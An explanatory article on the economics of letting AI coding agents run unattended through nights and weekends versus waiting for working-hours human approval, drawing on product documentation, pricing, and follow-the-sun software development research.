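# Round-the-clock unattended AI agents and agents that wait for working-hours approval: what the extra hours are worth

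## What happens to a gated agent when its reviewers go home?

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. It works through a task in many steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot read a program's files, edit them, run the tests, look at what failed and try again. A single job can take hours, and sometimes continues after the person who assigned it has left work.

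Many teams set up gates, points where an agent must stop until a person approves. If the approvers keep office hours, an agent that reaches a gate in the evening sits idle until someone comes in the next morning. Other teams let their agents run unattended through nights and weekends, which adds many running hours. It is less clear how much finished work those hours produce, and whether a team has to give up its gates to get the extra hours.

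Gates differ in what the person approves. A step gate covers a single action, such as running one command. A plan gate covers the agent's plan before it starts changing anything. A release gate covers the finished result before it takes effect, which in software usually means before someone merges the new code into the version everybody uses. Teams can combine these gates. Gate spacing is the time an agent can work after one approval before it needs the next. Under working-hours gating, approvers are present only from 9:00 to 17:00, Monday to Friday. Unattended operation means the agent runs with no person available to answer it, approve its actions or stop it.

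A week has 168 hours, and office hours take up 40 of them. The four nights between Monday evening and Friday morning last 16 hours each, or 64 hours, and the weekend, from Friday at 17:00 to Monday at 9:00, is another 64. An agent that could run only while its reviewers were at their desks would therefore be idle for 128 hours a week, and an agent that never stopped would run 4.2 times as long.

Throughput is the accepted work finished per week, so running hours that produce code a reviewer throws away on Monday add nothing to it. Calendar time is the time from a job's start to its end, including idle hours. The two can change independently. For example, a second job that runs on Saturday afternoon may raise throughput without finishing the first job any sooner.

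### One job, from Friday to Monday

Suppose a team asks a coding agent at 15:00 on a Friday to replace an outdated library (a package of ready-made code) throughout a program, and the job needs twelve hours of running time. The figures are invented, and the example idealizes the reviewers by assuming they answer every prompt immediately while they are at work.

Suppose an agent with step gates needs approval every twenty minutes and starts a 12-hour task at 15:00 on Friday. Someone approves a last command at 17:00, and the agent runs until 17:20, then waits 63 hours and 40 minutes for the next approval. It resumes at 09:00 on Monday, stops again at 17:20, and finishes at 10:20 on Tuesday. The task has taken just over 91 hours of calendar time and about 35 approvals.

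If a plan gate and a release gate replace the step gates, the agent spends its first hour reading the code and writing a plan. A reviewer picks the plan up at 16:00, reads it for half an hour and approves it. The agent then works for eleven hours without a gate and finishes at 3:30 on Saturday morning. The night hours are fully unattended, so nobody is there to stop the agent if the plan turns out to be wrong. The result waits at the release gate until Monday at 9:00, a reviewer spends two hours on it, and the new code takes effect at 11:00, 68 hours after the agent started.

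The merge time depends heavily on whether the reviewer sees the plan before leaving. If the team had assigned the job ninety minutes later, at 16:30, the plan would have been ready at 17:30 and waited all weekend for approval. The agent would then have worked into Monday evening, after the reviewers had left again, and its code would have been merged on Tuesday at 11:00, a full day later than with the earlier start.

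With no gates, the agent plans, writes and merges its own code by 3:00 on Saturday, after twelve hours. It then has 54 hours before anybody comes in, enough for four more jobs of the same size. How much the team gains from the first job depends on who needs the new code over the weekend. If nobody does, the team gains two hours on Monday morning compared with a run that has a plan gate and a release gate, plus whatever part of the four further jobs is usable. If the new code is broken, customers may find out before the team does.

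### How coding agents ask for approval

The gates in real products are mostly settings that a user can change in a second or two. Anthropic's manual for Claude Code describes several. Manual mode is a step gate, in which the agent stops and asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and it normally cannot edit the source until the user approves. The user's options at that point include approving each edit and handing the rest of the run to auto mode.

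Auto mode uses a second model, a classifier, in place of a person to check actions before they run. The classifier blocks actions that seem to go beyond the request or put something at risk, and the agent carries on without routine prompts. By default it blocks production deployments and the merging of changes that no human has approved. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, the prompts come back and an interactive session waits for a person. The classifier allows the agent to push code straight to a project's main branch unless the project's rules forbid it, so a team that wants a firm release gate has to build one into the repository. Earlier versions of Claude Code started in Manual mode, but recent ones start most interactive sessions in auto mode, so a user who wants a step gate must switch it on.

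Codex works a little differently, with separate settings for what the agent can reach and when it must ask for approval, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. On a user's own machine, the operating system confines the agent to a sandbox, normally the project's folder with the network switched off. The agent reads, edits and runs commands freely inside the sandbox and stops for approval when it needs to go outside. A user can tighten this so that any command not on a trusted list needs approval, or choose a policy called "never", under which the agent does not stop to ask.

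How often a sandboxed agent stops for approval depends on its task as well as its settings. An agent that tidies up code within one folder may work for hours without needing approval, while one that must download a package needs it in the first few minutes.

Release gates usually sit where a team stores its code. On GitHub that is the pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes, which shows reviewers every altered line. Copilot's cloud agent works on a branch, a separate copy of the code that leaves the main version untouched. According to *Agent execution limits and protections* from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, it is up to a person to review the changes, ask for more work or discard them. If the repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who gave the agent its task, so an engineer who logs in on Saturday to review her own agent's work cannot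 release it alone.

A smaller gate before that one holds up automated tests. Many projects run their tests through GitHub Actions, an automation service. Because those runs may have access to passwords and other secrets, GitHub by default doesn't start them on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button. An agent that finishes early on Saturday may therefore not have those test results before Monday.

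### Running with the laptop closed

An agent can stop on Friday evening because it is waiting for approval, or because it runs on a laptop and the owner has shut the lid. The makers have dealt with the second problem by moving agents onto their own servers. A Claude Code session in the cloud keeps running after the user closes the laptop, and the user can check on it from a phone. If the agent asks a question and nobody replies, the session sits idle and continues when the user returns and answers, as long as the cloud machine has not expired. A gated agent in the cloud still has to wait for approval. Some people do keep answering after hours, and OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* recommends checking in on long tasks from another device.

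Scheduled runs need nobody present at the start. Anthropic launched them for Claude Code in April 2026 with *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) and now calls them scheduled tasks. The user saves an instruction, the code it applies to and the connections to other services, and the agent runs hourly, nightly, weekly or in response to an event such as an error alarm. One suggested use is a run every weeknight that labels new bug reports and assigns them to people, so the team has a sorted list in the morning. These runs normally start in auto mode. If a run reaches an action that still needs a person, it shows a prompt that, according to Anthropic, "waits until someone answers it". The run history marks a run as succeeded if the session ended without a reported failure, whether or not the agent did the work.

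According to OpenAI's *Automations*, Codex's scheduled runs use the "never" approval policy wherever the organisation permits it, so an action that the sandbox forbids fails at once instead of waiting for approval. Findings go to an inbox for the user to read later. Runs tied to a project on the user's own computer need the Codex app open, so closing the laptop still ends them. ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can wait for approval. If an action that sends a message or changes data elsewhere needs approval, the task pauses until the user has reviewed it, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*.

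An agent that waits overnight for approval loses the remaining hours but can resume where it stopped. If the unapproved action fails instead, the agent can go on to the rest of the job, but reviewers may find when they return that a step in the middle is missing.

### Why the idle hours matter

If idle agents are expensive, companies have a commercial reason to remove human approval, and during 2026 the makers of agents gave them several ways to do it. In March, GitHub let administrators drop the click that starts the automated tests, saying that waiting for it slows feedback on the agent's work (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that with this option, unreviewed code written by Copilot may gain write access to the repository. In April, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous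 human oversight* (2026) that frequent stops for approval carry large productivity costs and often make long background sessions impossible. In September, GitHub began to let an approval from Copilot's own reviewer count toward the number that a repository requires before code is merged (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

Both GitHub options are off until an administrator turns them on. None of the three announcements gives idle nights or weekends as the reason for the change. They focus on interruptions, which slow work during working hours too. So companies already have a reason to remove human approval, and it is unclear how much idle nights add to it. If the nights are worth a lot, a company that keeps human approval gives up a lot to a rival that doesn't, but if they are worth little, it loses almost nothing.

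Agents do not get tired, so they could work during the 128 hours a week when everyone is away. OpenAI's *Automations* (2026), a short lesson for Codex users, describes roughly this: the agent returns at the scheduled time, does the work and has a result ready for review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a more impressive case, in which Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, with a numerical score for progress. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the measured gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. A single agent limited to a 40-hour week would have needed twenty weeks to work 800 hours. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules beforehand, which is not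 done for most jobs.

Scheduled runs in Claude Code draw on the same subscription allowance as daytime sessions, so a team that uses up its allowance during the day has none left for the night. Anthropic then rejects further runs until the allowance renews, unless the organisation pays for extra usage.

The opposite intuition is that most of the night is unusable. An agent that works alone for 16 hours will sooner or later meet a question that only a person can answer, or make an early mistake and build on it. Any work it finishes must still wait for the same reviewers, who have the same eight hours a day. Anthropic expects review to become the bottleneck for its own engineers if they cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, and extra hours of writing would then only make the queue longer.

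Another, simpler objection is that agent hours are not scarce in the way factory machine hours are. A Claude Code user can start several cloud sessions at once, so a team that wants more agent work could run five agents at 10:00, while its reviewers are at work, instead of one agent through the night. This works for separate jobs but helps much less with a single long job in which each step needs the result of the one before, because extra agents cannot start on the later steps. For that kind of job, working through the night is the only way to finish sooner.

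## How many extra hours can unattended running add?

Few gated agents run for exactly the 40 office hours a week that the factor of 4.2 is based on. If a reviewer approves an agent's plan late in the day, the agent keeps working into the evening, while an agent that needs approval every few minutes loses much of the working day as well as the night. The gain from removing the gates therefore depends on how long the agent could work between them.

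### The ceiling, by gate spacing

A simple model gives an upper limit on the extra hours. It assumes that one agent has an endless supply of work, never breaks down and never has its work rejected. One reviewer, working office hours, turns to each approval gate as soon as the agent reaches it and takes half an hour to approve, while the agent waits. The results are calculated from these assumptions, not measured on a real team. The model counts every hour the agent works, even a night spent building on a mistake made at 18:00.

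Suppose an agent needs approval after every four hours of running. It is waiting when the reviewer arrives at 9:00, and she approves at 9:30. It runs until 13:30, waits half an hour for the next approval, then runs from 14:00 to 18:00, finishing an hour after she leaves. Nobody looks at the result until 9:00 the next working day. The agent therefore runs eight hours a day, or 40 hours a week.

If approval gates are sixteen hours apart, an agent that starts at 9:30 a.m. reaches the next gate at 1:30 a.m. It waits seven and a half hours for the reviewer and starts again once the work is approved. Five such runs a week total 80 hours. Friday's run ends at 1:30 a.m. on Saturday, so the agent is still idle for most of the weekend.

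| Gate spacing | Approvals a week | Agent hours a week | Agent hours if reviewers worked round the clock | Gain from removing the gates (168 ÷ agent hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 hours | 40 | 20 | 84 | 8.4 times |
| 4 hours | 10 | 40 | 149 | 4.2 times |
| 16 hours | 5 | 80 | 163 | 2.1 times |
| 64 hours | 2 | 128 | 167 | 1.3 times |

The less often an agent has to stop for approval, the less a team gains by removing approval entirely. If a team goes from approving every half hour of work to approving every 16 hours, the agent's week grows from 20 hours to 80, and the reviewer's time on approvals falls from 20 hours a week to 2.5. Removing approval after that slightly more than doubles the agent's hours.

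Slow approval accounts for part of the factor of 8.4. At half-hour spacing, the agent spends as long waiting for the reviewer to read as it spends working, so it would run only 84 hours a week even if reviewers were at their desks round the clock. Limiting reviews to office hours then divides those 84 hours by 4.2. At wider spacings, reading time hardly matters, and almost all of the loss comes from the closed office.

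The hours do not rise smoothly between the rows, because they depend on what time of day the agent reaches a gate. An agent with a gate every seven hours starts at 9:30 and reaches the next one at 16:30. The reviewer approves before she leaves, the agent works until midnight, and the week comes to 70 hours. With a gate every eight hours, the agent reaches it at 17:30, after she has left, and the week comes to 40 hours, which is 30 fewer.

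### What practitioners have estimated

Published estimates cluster around a doubling of weekly hours. In *24/7 Development Strategy*, a how-to article for programmers, Phoenix starts with a developer's 40-hour week and adds an agent that runs from midnight to 5:00 on five nights and for eight hours on each weekend day. The total is 81 hours, an increase of 102%.

Phoenix reaches a total similar to the 80 hours in the table by adding a person's hours to an agent's. His agent does nothing during the day and uses 41 of the 128 hours outside office time. Even 41 hours is generous, since his sample script limits the agent to five tickets a night (a ticket is a written request for a change to the software) and thirty minutes per ticket. That is at most two and a half hours a night, half of what he counts. He also describes a week in which the developer finishes 18 tickets instead of 1.5. Twice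 the hours cannot produce twelve times the tickets unless the agent's tickets are much smaller, so the example is best read as an illustration.

In *The 168 hour week*, the pseudonymous programmer 0x4d44 tried to keep one agent busy all week and reached "nearer to 80 hours in a good week". At the time, most tasks kept an agent going for only a couple of hours before it needed a person. Under the table's assumptions, an agent that needs a person every two hours runs for 40 hours a week. The other 40 came from 0x4d44 checking on the agents every few hours in the evenings and at weekends, which was possible because 0x4d44 works at home. The extra hours therefore came mostly from longer reviewing hours, and unattended running contributed little.

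A larger claim comes from the consultancy McKinsey, whose *Rewiring software delivery for the agentic era* reports that several companies handing work to agents each evening have seen productivity rise three- to fivefold with teams 60% smaller. If productivity here means output per person, these smaller teams produce between 1.2 and 2 times as much as before. That is a good result, but well short of the 4.2 times that clock arithmetic gives if no added hour is wasted. McKinsey also credits much of the gain to redesigned work and not to the hours alone.

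### Would more agents in the daytime do as well?

If a job splits into three equal, independent parts, three agents working for eight hours do as much as one agent working for 24. Over a full week, it takes 4.2 agents working office hours to match one that runs continuously, because the office-hours agents are also idle at weekends.

OpenAI's figures show how easily people can confuse running agents for longer with running more of them at once. The company reported that in mid-August its research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift, where an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. Tunguz, a technology investor, asks whether this threefold gain is simply an AI working 24 hours while a person works eight. It could be, but he also reports that the typical researcher ran four agents in parallel. If the two figures describe the same people, each agent needed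 to run for only about six and a quarter hours a day, which fits within one human shift.

However, daytime agents need approvals during the day. In the half-hour row of the table, one agent takes up half of the reviewer's time, a second takes up the rest, and a third would only wait. Adding agents works well when the approval gates are far apart, which is also when an agent can work overnight.

Parallel agents also interfere with each other's work. 0x4d44's project has about 200,000 lines of code, and even two people working on it with agents ran into constant merge conflicts, where two sets of changes touch the same lines and somebody has to reconcile them. Giving each agent its own copy of the code only added conflicts between 0x4d44's own agents. Letting several agents edit the same copy at once worked better, as long as they had different jobs. Replacing four agents running for 40 hours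 each with one running for 168 gives nearly the same total hours with nothing to reconcile, but this failed in practice because the agent kept needing help.

The deeper limit is that some steps must follow others. A project's critical path is its longest chain of such steps, and the project can't finish sooner than that chain allows, however many agents work on it. 0x4d44 ran into this when planning ahead, because many tasks on the list depended on the outcome of earlier ones, so nobody could specify them in advance.

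Suppose a team wants to know why its speech-recognition program makes mistakes on noisy recordings. It plans eight experiments, each based on the result of the one before. Each experiment takes one agent six hours. The agent spends two hours studying the last result and setting up the next test, then runs the test on four batches of recordings, which take an hour each. The 48 hours of work start on Monday at 9:00.

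| Arrangement | Last experiment ends |
| --- | --- |
| One agent, running only from 9:00 to 17:00 | Monday of the next week, 17:00 |
| One agent, with a half-hour approval in office hours between experiments | Thursday, 22:00 |
| Four agents, running only from 9:00 to 17:00 | Wednesday, 17:00 |
| One agent, unattended | Wednesday, 9:00 |
| Four agents, unattended | Tuesday, 9:00 |

Four agents can each take one batch of recordings, which shortens an experiment from six hours to three. They cannot shorten the two hours of study and set-up. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, puts this in a formula. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and n workers divide the rest evenly, the work goes faster by a factor of

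1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ n).

Here s is one third, so four agents double the speed. As n grows, the speedup approaches 1 ÷ s, which is three. Even if unlimited agents could split the recordings into pieces of any size, the sixteen hours of study and set-up would remain, and in office hours that work takes until Tuesday at 17:00.

Extra running hours have no such limit, because running overnight speeds up the sequential part of the work as much as the rest. The gains from extra agents and extra hours also multiply, which is why four unattended agents finish on Tuesday morning. If the test in each experiment were a single, indivisible four-hour run, four agents working office hours would finish on Monday of the next week, no sooner than one agent would. One unattended agent would still finish on Wednesday morning.

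The second row of the table is closest to how a careful team would work. An agent that stops for approval after every experiment finishes on Thursday night, and the team sees the result on Friday at 9:00. That is two days later than the unattended agent, but well before the agent that runs only in office hours. With an approval stop every six hours, the agent still runs for part of each evening.

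### When nights add cheap work, and when they only add speed

The choice between more agents and longer hours also depends on how a team pays for compute, the computing capacity that runs the model.

Many companies pay by the token, the word fragment suppliers use to measure text. In September 2026, OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens read by its strongest model and $50 per million written, at any hour, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. At those prices, 24 hours of agent work costs about the same whether one agent runs around the clock or three agents each work eight hours and finish by 17:00. Three agents may cost slightly more, since each has to read the shared files. Running an agent overnight therefore finishes work sooner but doesn't make it cheaper, and if the work can be divided, adding daytime agents finishes it sooner still.

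OpenAI also limits how many tokens a customer can use per minute. For GPT-6 Astra, the limit ranges from 500,000 in the lowest paying tier to 40 million in the highest. A small customer with many agents can reach its limit during the day, so running agents at night does add capacity for that customer.

#### Owned machines

A company that owns its servers, or rents them for a fixed sum, pays for them at night whether or not it uses them. If a server costs $3,360 a week, each hour of use costs $84 when agents run for 40 hours, and $20 plus some electricity when they run for all 168. The company could buy more servers and run more agents by day, but those servers would also stand idle at night.

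Economists have studied this problem in factories for decades, under the name of capital utilisation. Shapiro (1996), in *Macroeconomic Implications of Variation in the Workweek of Capital*, treats the services of machinery as the number of machines multiplied by the hours they run, so a firm can get more from the same machines by adding a shift. It must also hire workers and buy materials and energy for those hours, and night workers in American manufacturing cost at least 25% more. He points out that if longer running cost nothing extra, firms would extend it until the last hour produced nothing.

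Firms run their machines for far less than the 168 hours in a week. Shapiro's data from a Census Bureau survey of plants show that American manufacturing capital ran for an average of 97 hours a week between 1974 and 1992. *Using the Survey of Plant Capacity to Measure Capital Utilization* (Gorodnichenko and Shapiro, 2011) reports that the average is as low as 55 by some measures. So machines that firms have already bought stand idle for between 71 and 113 hours a week. The measures differ partly because researchers average the plants in different ways. A plant with three shifts employs three times as many people as a one-shift plant with the same machines, so an average weighted by employment counts it three times as heavily.

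An agent on an owned server needs no night wage, so on Shapiro's reasoning its owner should run it until the extra hours are worth almost nothing. Approval gates change this, because a gated agent needs an approver at night just as a machine tool needs an operator. A team that wants the agent to run all 168 hours of the week must pay someone to approve its actions outside working hours, let it do more without approval, or remove the gates. In deciding how long to run an unwatched agent, the owner has to weigh other drawbacks, such as mistakes and the checking that follows, in place of the night wage.

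#### Rationed compute

Subscriptions lie between the two. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee for a limited allowance, and the design of the limit determines whether running at night is worth anything. Claude Code has two limits, according to *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026). One covers a rolling five-hour window that opens with the user's first message, and the other covers a week and resets at a fixed time.

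If the five-hour limit were the only one, running an agent nonstop would more than triple the windows a subscriber could use. Someone who works from 9:00 to 17:00 can open two windows a day, at 9:00 and 14:00, or ten in a working week. An agent that never stops would use more than 33 a week. Anthropic introduced the weekly cap after finding that a few users ran Claude Code in the background around the clock, according to the software company Tessl. Vonk dates the cap to August 2025.

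Under a weekly cap, night running adds only the capacity a subscriber would otherwise leave unused, so it helps light daytime users most and doesn't help the heaviest users. Suppose, for example, that the cap equals ten full windows. A developer who fills two windows every working day has used up the cap by Friday evening, while a developer who fills only one a day has half of it left to use at night.

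In May 2026 Anthropic doubled the five-hour allowance, which it attributed to new computing capacity, including all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). A week later it raised the weekly allowance by half in a promotion that it eventually extended to the end of August (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). These changes made nights slightly less useful. A full window now used twice as many tokens, but the weekly allowance had grown by only half, so a subscriber who had needed ten full windows to exhaust it now needed seven and a half. Vonk schedules his heavy work for the hours just after the weekly reset, whatever time of day that is.

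In the second half of March 2026, Anthropic made nights worth more by doubling the five-hour allowance outside weekday peak hours, which were 8:00 to 14:00 US Eastern time (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). The May announcement also ended a separate rule that had cut some subscribers' allowance at peak times.

#### Off-peak discounts

In 2026 some AI suppliers began varying their prices by time of day, as electricity companies have long done. The Chinese company DeepSeek halves its prices outside peak hours, which are 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 in Beijing, Monday to Friday. In September, according to DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, a million output tokens from its V4-Pro model cost $3.96 at peak times and $1.98 at others. Weekends have been entirely off-peak since late August, which DeepSeek said would help balance the load on its computers, as reported in The Standard's *DeepSeek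 applies off-peak API pricing on weekends, slashing bills by half*.

Before August, V4-Pro cost $0.87 at all hours, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). The discounted price is now more than twice that, and the full price is more than four times as much.

Whether the cheap hours fall at night depends on where the team is. The averages below are calculated from DeepSeek's timetable, assuming that an agent writes at a steady rate and that London and New York are on summer time.

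| Team in | Average price of a million tokens, 9:00 to 17:00 | Average price, 17:00 to 9:00 on a weeknight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing | $3.47 | $2.10 |
| London | $2.48 | $2.60 |
| New York | $1.98 | $2.85 |

Running agents at night saves a team in Beijing about 40% but costs a team in New York about 44% more, because the Chinese working day falls during the American night.

Qoder, a coding tool based in Singapore, has a similar scheme with different hours. In July, Qoder (2026) announced discounts on the Chinese model Qwen3.7-Max from 14:00 to midnight Universal Time, when a task uses 0.1 of a credit instead of 0.25. Those hours are 7:00 to 17:00 in California, and Qoder advertised that they fall during the Western workday. A Californian team that ran its agents at night instead would pay two and a half times as much for the same tasks.

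These suppliers discount the hours when their own customers are quiet, which gives American and European teams little reason to run agents at night and sometimes a reason to avoid it. Price differences between hours are also small compared with those between models. Fortune puts Anthropic's Fable 5 at $50 per million tokens written, more than twelve times DeepSeek's peak price, and OpenAI charges a fifth as much for GPT-6 Sol as for GPT-6 Astra.

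### What a day sooner is worth

When running overnight only makes a result arrive sooner, the value of the extra hours depends on the cost of delay, which is how much the team loses for each day it waits. If the noisy-recording errors drive away customers worth $1,000 a day, an unattended agent that reports on Wednesday morning instead of Friday morning saves $2,000. If the team can only ship its fix in a release at the end of the month, getting the report two days earlier saves nothing.

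The loss from delay can vary from day to day. A bid for a contract due on Monday at 9:00 is worth as much finished on Sunday night as on Saturday, but it is worthless if finished at noon on Monday. The 64 hours of the weekend may therefore be worth the whole contract. A tidier test suite loses almost no value if it is delayed, so a team that runs an agent on it all night gains only if the capacity would otherwise go unused.

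Suppliers also charge more for speed. OpenAI charges twice the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra in its Fast mode and half the standard rate in its Batch and Flex services, which are for work that can wait. A job that costs $100 at the standard rate costs $200 in Fast mode and $50 in Flex. Paying for Fast mode makes sense if the hours saved are worth more than the extra $100, which is plausible when an engineer is waiting for the answer.

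If the reviewer will first look at the result at 9:00, it makes no difference to her whether the agent finished at 22:00 or at 8:00, so the team can use OpenAI's slower half-price service overnight without delaying her. Tunguz reports that the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day by mid-August. Running all of that at half price would save more than $300 a day. OpenAI's prices don't change with the time of day, so the same discount is available at noon, but during the day a slow agent may hold up a person.

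The critical path also limits the value of speed. Suppose an agent works through the weekend and finishes a new payment page on Sunday, but the launch also needs a contract the company's lawyers will not sign until Thursday. The page is off the critical path, so finishing it before Thursday does not bring the launch forward. If the lawyers had signed on the Friday before, the weekend's work would have brought the launch forward by days.

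## What did follow-the-sun software teams gain?

Every extra hour of work on a critical-path job brings completion closer. Long before they had AI agents, software companies tried to gain extra hours through follow-the-sun development, in which a team ends its day by passing unfinished work to a team in another time zone, which continues while the first team sleeps. Researchers call each transfer a handoff.

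*Empirical Evidence in Follow the Sun Software Development* (Kroll, Richardson and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to customer service, where companies wanted somebody available at every hour. The first documented attempt in software came in 1997, when IBM spread one project over five teams in five countries (Czekster, Fernandes and colleagues, 2011, *Follow-The-Sun Methodology in a Stochastic Modeling Perspective*). IBM kept the five sites but gave up the daily handoffs because they caused too much trouble (Kroll, 2014, *A Software Process Model for Follow the Sun Development*).

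A decade later, Carmel, Dubinsky and Espinosa formally defined the practice in *Follow the sun software development* (2009) as software work that one site hands each day to another many time zones away, mainly to shorten development. Kroll and colleagues list Carmel's four conditions: the project has at least two sites in different time zones, the sites depend heavily on each other's work, the project aims to finish sooner, and it does finish sooner.

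Under the last condition, a project that passes its work around every night and still finishes late doesn't count as follow-the-sun. Counting only the projects that fit the definition therefore can't give the method's success rate, because it leaves out failed attempts.

The condition about dependence separates follow-the-sun from round-the-clock work, in which each shift does something different. An agent that spends the night on a job it began at 15:00 is doing something close to follow-the-sun work, and the job ends sooner. If the agent instead sorts new bug reports each night while engineers build features by day, it is doing round-the-clock work, which raises throughput without shortening any of the engineers' jobs.

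### What a handoff costs

In theory, two sites halve a project's calendar time and three cut it by 67%, because the work advances for 16 or 24 hours a day instead of eight. Three sites eight hours apart, each working Monday to Friday, cover 120 consecutive hours and then stop for the 48-hour weekend. That is three times one team's weekly hours, compared with 4.2 times for an agent that never stops.

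The theory also leaves out the time teams spend on handoffs. A team starts its day by finding out what the last team did and ends it by explaining its own work to the next. Czekster and colleagues modelled a site that spends an hour on each, which leaves six hours of an eight-hour day. In their model, the site also has a 50% chance of having to redo something after catching up, before it can continue. They chose these values to illustrate the model and did not measure them.

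Suppose a job needs 120 hours of work in a fixed order, so one team takes 15 working days. The table shows how long two or three sites would take if each lost some of its shift to handoffs and rework.

| Hours lost in each eight-hour shift | Two sites | Three sites | Working hours paid for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.5 days | 5 days | 120 |
| 1 | 8.6 days | 5.7 days | 137 |
| 2 | 10 days | 6.7 days | 160 |
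| 4 | 15 days | 10 days | 240 |

If n sites each lose a share c of the shift, the saving in calendar time is

1 − 1 ÷ (n × (1 − c)).

If each site loses two hours per shift, c is a quarter, so two sites save a third of the time instead of half, and three sites save 56% instead of 67%. The saving disappears when each site loses half its shift with two sites, or two thirds with three. The table slightly understates the savings, because a single team also needs a few minutes each morning to remember where it was.

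The wage bill rises even as calendar time falls. With two hours lost, the company pays for 160 hours of work to get 120. Kroll's thesis therefore describes follow-the-sun as a method for projects where the client needs the software quickly and does not mind the cost.

Carmel, Espinosa and Dubinsky (2010) argue in *"Follow the Sun" Workflow in Global Software Development* that follow-the-sun work shortens a project only if less coordination within each site and higher personal productivity together outweigh the extra coordination between sites. Coordination within a site could fall because smaller teams have fewer pairs of people who may need to talk to each other. Six people in one office form 15 pairs, while three sites of two people have one pair each. But each site also has to understand the work the previous one left behind, and Carmel and colleagues consider efficient handoffs the most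 important condition.

A bad handoff can delay work by far more than the hour set aside for it. Espinosa and Carmel (2004), in *The Impact of Time Separation on Coordination in Global Software Teams*, divide the burden of coordinating across time zones into communication, clarification, delay and rework. In a familiar pattern they describe, one person sends an email, the recipient does not fully understand it and asks, the sender explains again, the recipient misreads the explanation, and a week has gone by. Experienced people break this chain by telephoning, but that only works when both sides are at work. At one Californian company, the British experts liked to start early and the Californians liked to start late, so their hours did not overlap, and during a run of urgent fixes the two groups exchanged a single batch of email a day.

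### What the experiments measured

Researchers have tested follow-the-sun mostly in laboratories. Kroll and colleagues found 57 papers on it, reporting 32 separate studies. Only five papers evaluated a technique that somebody had put into practice. Seven relied on a controlled experiment alone, and six of those experiments took place entirely in a laboratory.

The 2009 paper by Carmel and colleagues includes the first test of speed, a quasi-experiment, which lacks the full controls of a true experiment. It compared teams working in one place with distributed teams that passed work between sites. Both used agile practices, building software in short rounds and settling details as they went. According to Kroll, the follow-the-sun teams were faster. She also writes that the time spent on development increased by 10%, which is hard to interpret. Both can be true if the teams finished earlier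 on the calendar but put in more hours. If the 10% instead refers to the gain in speed, it falls far short of the halving of development time that is theoretically possible with two sites.

A year later, van Solingen and Valkema (2010), in *The Impact of Number of Sites in a Follow the Sun Setting*, varied how many sites took part in the daily cycle. They measured the speed of the whole chain, the speed of individuals, and accuracy, which they judged by defects. On average, as Kroll reports, the chain worked faster with more sites, which is unsurprising because each added site adds working hours to the day. The effect on accuracy was harder to determine, so the study gives managers weaker evidence about how much of the extra work was correct.

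Kroll describes a third experiment, in which Espinosa, Nan and Carmel asked 42 pairs of students to simulate a follow-the-sun project with different amounts of overlap between their working hours. The pairs worked faster when their hours overlapped completely or not at all than when they overlapped in part. One possible reason is that people who share no hours stop waiting for each other and write everything down, while people who share a few hours save their questions for those hours. The experiment was too small and artificial to confirm this explanation, but it does suggest that a few shared hours can be worse than none.

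Other experiments tested ways of running follow-the-sun development. In *Follow-the-Sun Software Development*, Kroll, Santos and colleagues (2012) set out to evaluate both adaptive approaches, which change plans along the way, and prescriptive ones, which fix them beforehand. Hess and Audy tested a daily handoff routine built on short meetings and on tests that developers write before the code. Kroll reports that the routine reduced the difficulties teams had during development. The next team can learn from the tests what the code should do, even while the previous team is asleep.

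These laboratory experiments leave out much of what makes real projects hard. The students don't have to understand a large, old program or deal with a customer who changes the requirements, and they don't work together for the months it takes small misunderstandings to pile up. But they may also be worse at handoffs than professionals who have practised them, so it is not clear whether the experiments overstate or understate the gains from follow-the-sun work.

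### What companies found

Evidence from industry is thin and mostly discouraging. In 2004, Espinosa and Carmel knew of no company that regularly used follow-the-sun successfully. Many teams reported occasional gains, perhaps once a week, but daily use was too difficult because each site depended on the other's work and communication had to be nearly perfect. Espinosa and Carmel had seen it work for small, separate tasks such as fixing bugs and answering technical support calls.

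Kroll's thesis collects the individual cases. An American and Indian project that Ramesh and Dennis studied in 2002 finished within its estimated time, although developers often failed to record their code changes and the person in charge struggled to manage activity over 24 hours. At IBM, one project merged an American and an Australian team and succeeded. Three other IBM projects, in which American and Indian teams worked on the same code, failed, which Kroll attributes to inexperience, tight schedules and budgets, cultural differences and trouble with time zones. Hewlett-Packard used the method from Monday to Friday during the development phase of its projects. Intel's experts considered it unworkable for software, and managers at Infosys, the Indian outsourcing company, said they had never run a project that way.

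Infosys later helped pay for a trial in which Kroll, Prikladnicki and colleagues (2013) ran a follow-the-sun project to see whether the method was feasible. They report that companies had tried it and abandoned it because it was so hard to put into practice. Kroll then presented a panel of experts with a set of practices, including a daily half-hour handoff with each site and at least one hour of overlap between the two sites' working days. If half an hour is enough, a site working the eight-hour shifts in the table, with one handoff at each end, would lose an hour a day, half of what Czekster and colleagues assumed.

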